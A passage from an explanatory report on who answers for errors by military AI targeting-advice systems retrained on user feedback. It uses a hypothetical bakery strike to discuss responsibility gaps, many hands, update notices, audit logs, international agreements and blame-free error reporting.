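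Developers and labellers could face prosecution for knowingly helping someone commit a war crime, but not normally for careless work. The duty to verify targets probably doesn't apply to them, because in March they were not planning any particular attack. The law therefore holds the commander most responsible, although the people it holds least responsible could have found the mistake by rechecking five buildings.

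### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines create harms for which nobody can fairly answer. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience.
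3. After enough learning, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of what it does, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that nobody can when a fully autonomous weapon picks the wrong target, because the programmers may have disclosed that it could make mistakes, the commander could not control its choice, and the machine can't suffer a punishment. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

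His argument doesn't directly apply to advisory systems, because a commander decides on each attack. It could still apply if the commander approves names or buildings so quickly that the decision is a formality. The ICRC calls this human role a "rubber stamp".

Matthias's second premise is the weakest for most of the systems in earlier sections. With batch updates, people choose the examples, run the training and approve the release, so the machine doesn't change its own rules unattended. The premise is more plausible for a shared memory that writes its own rules after each task and passes them to other users within seconds.

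The usual reply is that people remain responsible for training, approving and deploying a system even if they can't predict its individual outputs. A garage that skips a brake inspection knows what kind of accident bad brakes cause, though not where the car will crash. Similarly, any developer could have foreseen that counting "worth a look" as "workshop" would push innocent buildings up the list, even though none could have predicted a strike on this particular bakery. The reply works for errors that ordinary care would have revealed, but less well for side effects that experts did not expect, such as the early cases in which training on insecure code made a model malicious on other subjects. Once researchers had published those cases, developers could no longer call the effect unforeseeable.

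### When everyone contributed a little

Someone could accept this reply and still ask who exactly is to blame. Suppose eight analysts accepted the 20 bakeries, and none accepted more than three. If one had correctly rejected her three, the score would have settled at 27/40, or 0.675, and the June bakery would still have made the list. The analysts would have had to reject seven of the 20 to bring the score below 0.6, so each can truthfully say that doing her own job perfectly would not have kept the bakery off the list.

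When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is older than AI. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of law. He attributed the civilian deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. A learning system makes responsibility harder to assign because it adds more people to the chain of decisions and puts months between their contributions.

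The objection is weaker against people whose job covers the whole process. One analyst's care would not have saved the bakery, but the head of the training team could have saved it alone by asking what "accept" meant, and so could the approving official by demanding a recheck of the labels. The analysts still bear some blame, just as an employer can blame a guard for sleeping on duty even if six other guards were asleep too.

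A system like this one probably doesn't create a responsibility gap in principle, but one may easily arise in practice if the organisation never assigned anyone to check the labels.

### A user who doesn't know the model changed

Armed forces and suppliers often hold the human user ultimately responsible. Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, want the person in the loop to be "the final and sole decision-maker". Several of them work for HENSOLDT, a German company that makes military sensors, and a supplier benefits when responsibility rests with its customers. But their principle of traceability also covers designers and developers, and they link it to auditing, logging and responsibility for erroneous decisions.

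The principle is fair if the user can judge the advice. The analyst who passed the bakery in June could have asked for a daytime image, which might have shown the queue. If she had the time and the image was available, it is reasonable to blame her for not looking.

Her trust in the score is more excusable. Suppose that for months about three quarters of the buildings scoring 0.75 had turned out to be workshops, so she had learned what the score meant. Last week's update changed its meaning for buildings with hot roofs and night deliveries, only a quarter of which are workshops, and nobody told her. This differs from automation bias because checking the score against her own experience would have made her more confident.

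Explanations on the screen may not help much either. Anneken and colleagues describe a fishing boat that an image classifier has trouble identifying. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result, shows that the software treated the boat's harpoon as a sign of a military vessel. A sailor can see at once that this is a mistake. In the bakery case, the fault lay in the labels, which a heat map doesn't show. The map would highlight the hot roof and the trucks, and an analyst looking for workshops would find both reasonable.

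Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, recommends better technical knowledge for commanders and enough time to verify targets that an algorithm has generated. More time would have helped here, but a headquarters would need more analysts or a shorter list to allow it. Checking 50 buildings takes a little over three hours at four minutes each and nearly 17 hours at 20 minutes each. Technical knowledge would have helped only if it had led the commander to ask whether the model had changed, and if someone had been able to answer.

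A force that wants to hold users responsible should therefore tell them when the model changes and how the change affects its scores. A notice might read: "New version since Monday. Buildings with night deliveries now score about 0.25 higher." Users also need time to check the advice and the freedom to reject it without being punished for causing delays. The ICRC similarly says that users should be able to understand, challenge and disregard outputs. If a force withholds these things, most of the blame should move to whoever withheld them.

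### Records, owners and officers

All the other proposals depend on logs. For each output, the log should record the model version, threshold, instructions and retrieved documents. For each model version, the force should keep the training data and the rule used to make the labels. Investigators of the bakery strike could then recheck the 30 acceptances, correct the labels and retrain the model. If the bakery's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25, they would have good evidence that the labels put it on the list, although they could not trace the output to a single example. With a large language model, the same experiment would be far more expensive, and they would have to repeat it because training runs differ by chance.

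Such records helped investigators after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Pentagon officials first told the public that the plane had been descending towards the ship at high speed. Sailors in the control room had reported a descent, but data recorded by the ship's Aegis system showed that the plane was climbing. The investigators blamed stress and an unconscious distortion of the data, and concluded that the equipment had worked properly. The Navy finished its investigation in under a month, and the Pentagon released a censored version that August. The investigators could establish what had happened from the recordings, but nobody was punished, and the question of who should answer for it was left unsettled. Their work was also easier than it would be with a model that had learned from its users, because Aegis followed fixed rules at the time.

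No armed force appears to have published a case in which records traced harm back to a learned update.

The American testing manual doesn't seem to name an owner for each update. Doing so would address the problem of many hands more directly. An owner needs the power to refuse a release and enough time to inspect it. Without both, the owner is just someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. A separate owner for the labels would also make sense, because the worst mistake in the bakery case happened before there was an update to approve.

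CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a responsible-AI officer in military units. This officer would spread knowledge about the systems, document their flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority, much as safety officers report mishaps. CSET also recommends regularly certifying units that use advisory systems. It offers no trial results for either recommendation.

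Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers have a similar role at a higher level, but they do not seem to have published any findings. A senior official can change a rule across the ministry, but only someone in the unit is likely to notice that analysts have started passing every building with a hot roof. It takes courage for a captain to report a fault in software that the general likes, so the unit's officer would need to report to someone outside the unit.

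Incident reports would be most useful before anyone is hurt. If five headquarters each notice a bakery scoring 0.75 in the week after the update and reject it, each will probably treat the score as an isolated mistake. A shared database would show all five, and the model's owner could roll it back. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that advises on responsible military AI, also saw value in databases of systems' possible risks and side effects, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

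Outside auditors can test whether the force keeps honest records. They would need security clearances, copies of the records that the force can't edit, and the right to choose their own cases. They could publish how many incidents they examined, how many involved an update, and whether the force corrected the faults, without naming a sensor or a place.

Secrecy is a better reason to limit who sees the evidence than to keep it from investigators. A court or inspector can examine classified logs in private. But when the same department holds the evidence and decides when to release the findings, as with the Minab strike, outsiders may wait a long time for them even if the records are complete.

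### What states have agreed

The most detailed international text is *Pathways to Action*, the outcome of a February 2026 summit in Spain on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its signatories agree that states and individuals, rather than machines, are responsible for decisions throughout a system's life, including failures to act. That wording is broad enough to cover developers who failed to ask what users meant by "accept".

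The text, which is not legally binding, also recommends audit trails, incident reporting, digital forensics, clear investigation processes, and protection of data against poisoning. It encourages each country to designate a chief responsible-AI officer or an equivalent. It calls for states to update their risk assessments as systems evolve, but it doesn't mention retraining on users' feedback. The poisoning clause concerns data that somebody has tampered with, so it wouldn't cover the bakery labels, which were wrong without any tampering.

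Fewer countries have endorsed the A Coruña declaration than the previous summit's document, which had more than 60 endorsements. On the day, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, and includes Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine but not Russia or Israel. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that this is the first of the three REAIM documents that neither the United States nor China supported.

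Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans described the difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear that their adversaries will restrict themselves less. This is a better argument against limits on what weapons may do than against keeping logs, because a force that can trace its own mistakes is at little disadvantage against an enemy that can't, and may well improve faster.

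The UN has produced more discussion than rules. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by the secretary-general, collects the views of member states. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution that set up further talks, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that its delegation now objected that the text might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. In the same explanation, the United States said it would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI.

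*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that those talks, held in Geneva in June 2026, covered Maven and other advisory systems as well as weapons. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges. The United States did not attend, Russia adamantly opposed binding measures, and the participants agreed on little beyond more talks. A separate conference on autonomous weapons ended in November with a similar result, according to *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026).

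Suppliers have received more attention this year. UNIDIR (2026), the UN research institute, argues that companies' choices about data and support after deployment directly affect accountability. With the UN human rights office, it has launched a framework for responsible industry behaviour. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR planned to consult companies in October. The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless a customer writes the terms into a contract.

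The ICRC's 2024 observations address the problem of learning more directly than the REAIM text does. The ICRC notes that these systems can change continuously during use and that an early error can spread through every later step. It holds that people are still accountable but concedes that individual criminal responsibility may become harder to enforce. It hasn't explained how a prosecutor should deal with a chain of small mistakes like the one behind the bakery strike.

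### Candour and blame

Any record that can trace a mistake can also be used to discipline the person who made it, and staff will notice this. An analyst who writes that she is 80 percent confident may expect a lawyer to ask about the other 20 percent after a bad strike. She can protect herself by writing 100 percent, by choosing "cannot tell" whenever she is in doubt, or by never reopening a case she got wrong.

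This would damage the training data. Suppose that in April the analysts begin to doubt some of their earlier acceptances. If they feel safe, they correct eight of the 20 bakeries, the retrained score is 22/40, or 0.55, and the June bakery stays off the list. If they fear punishment and correct only three, the score is 0.675 and the bakery goes on the list. No study appears to have measured this effect among military users of AI, but evidence from other dangerous jobs suggests that it is real.

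Aviation has dealt with the problem for decades. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, and it removes names from them before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has since received around two million reports. That is strong evidence that people will report mistakes when they feel protected, though it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

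The US military also separates learning from blame after an aircraft crash. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, while legal investigators gather their own evidence. Both can use the flight recorder's data.

An armed force could treat feedback in the same way. Investigators would have full access to automatic records such as the model version, the contents of the screen and the original clicks. The force would bar the use of voluntary corrections and comments in discipline, except where they reveal deliberate wrongdoing. It could also replace names with codes in the training data and give the key to an office outside the chain of command. Developers could still recheck every label from one account, but a commander couldn't look up whose account it was.

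Protection can go too far. States must investigate suspected war crimes, so no commander can promise immunity for them. A careless unit might also label embarrassing facts "safety information" to keep them from victims. The comparison with aviation is imperfect too, because pilots who report a fault protect themselves as well as their passengers, while an analyst far from the front is in no danger from a mislabelled bakery. She has less reason to speak up, so a force would probably have to ask for corrections regularly, for example by giving each analyst ten of her past acceptances to review every month, with newer images beside them.
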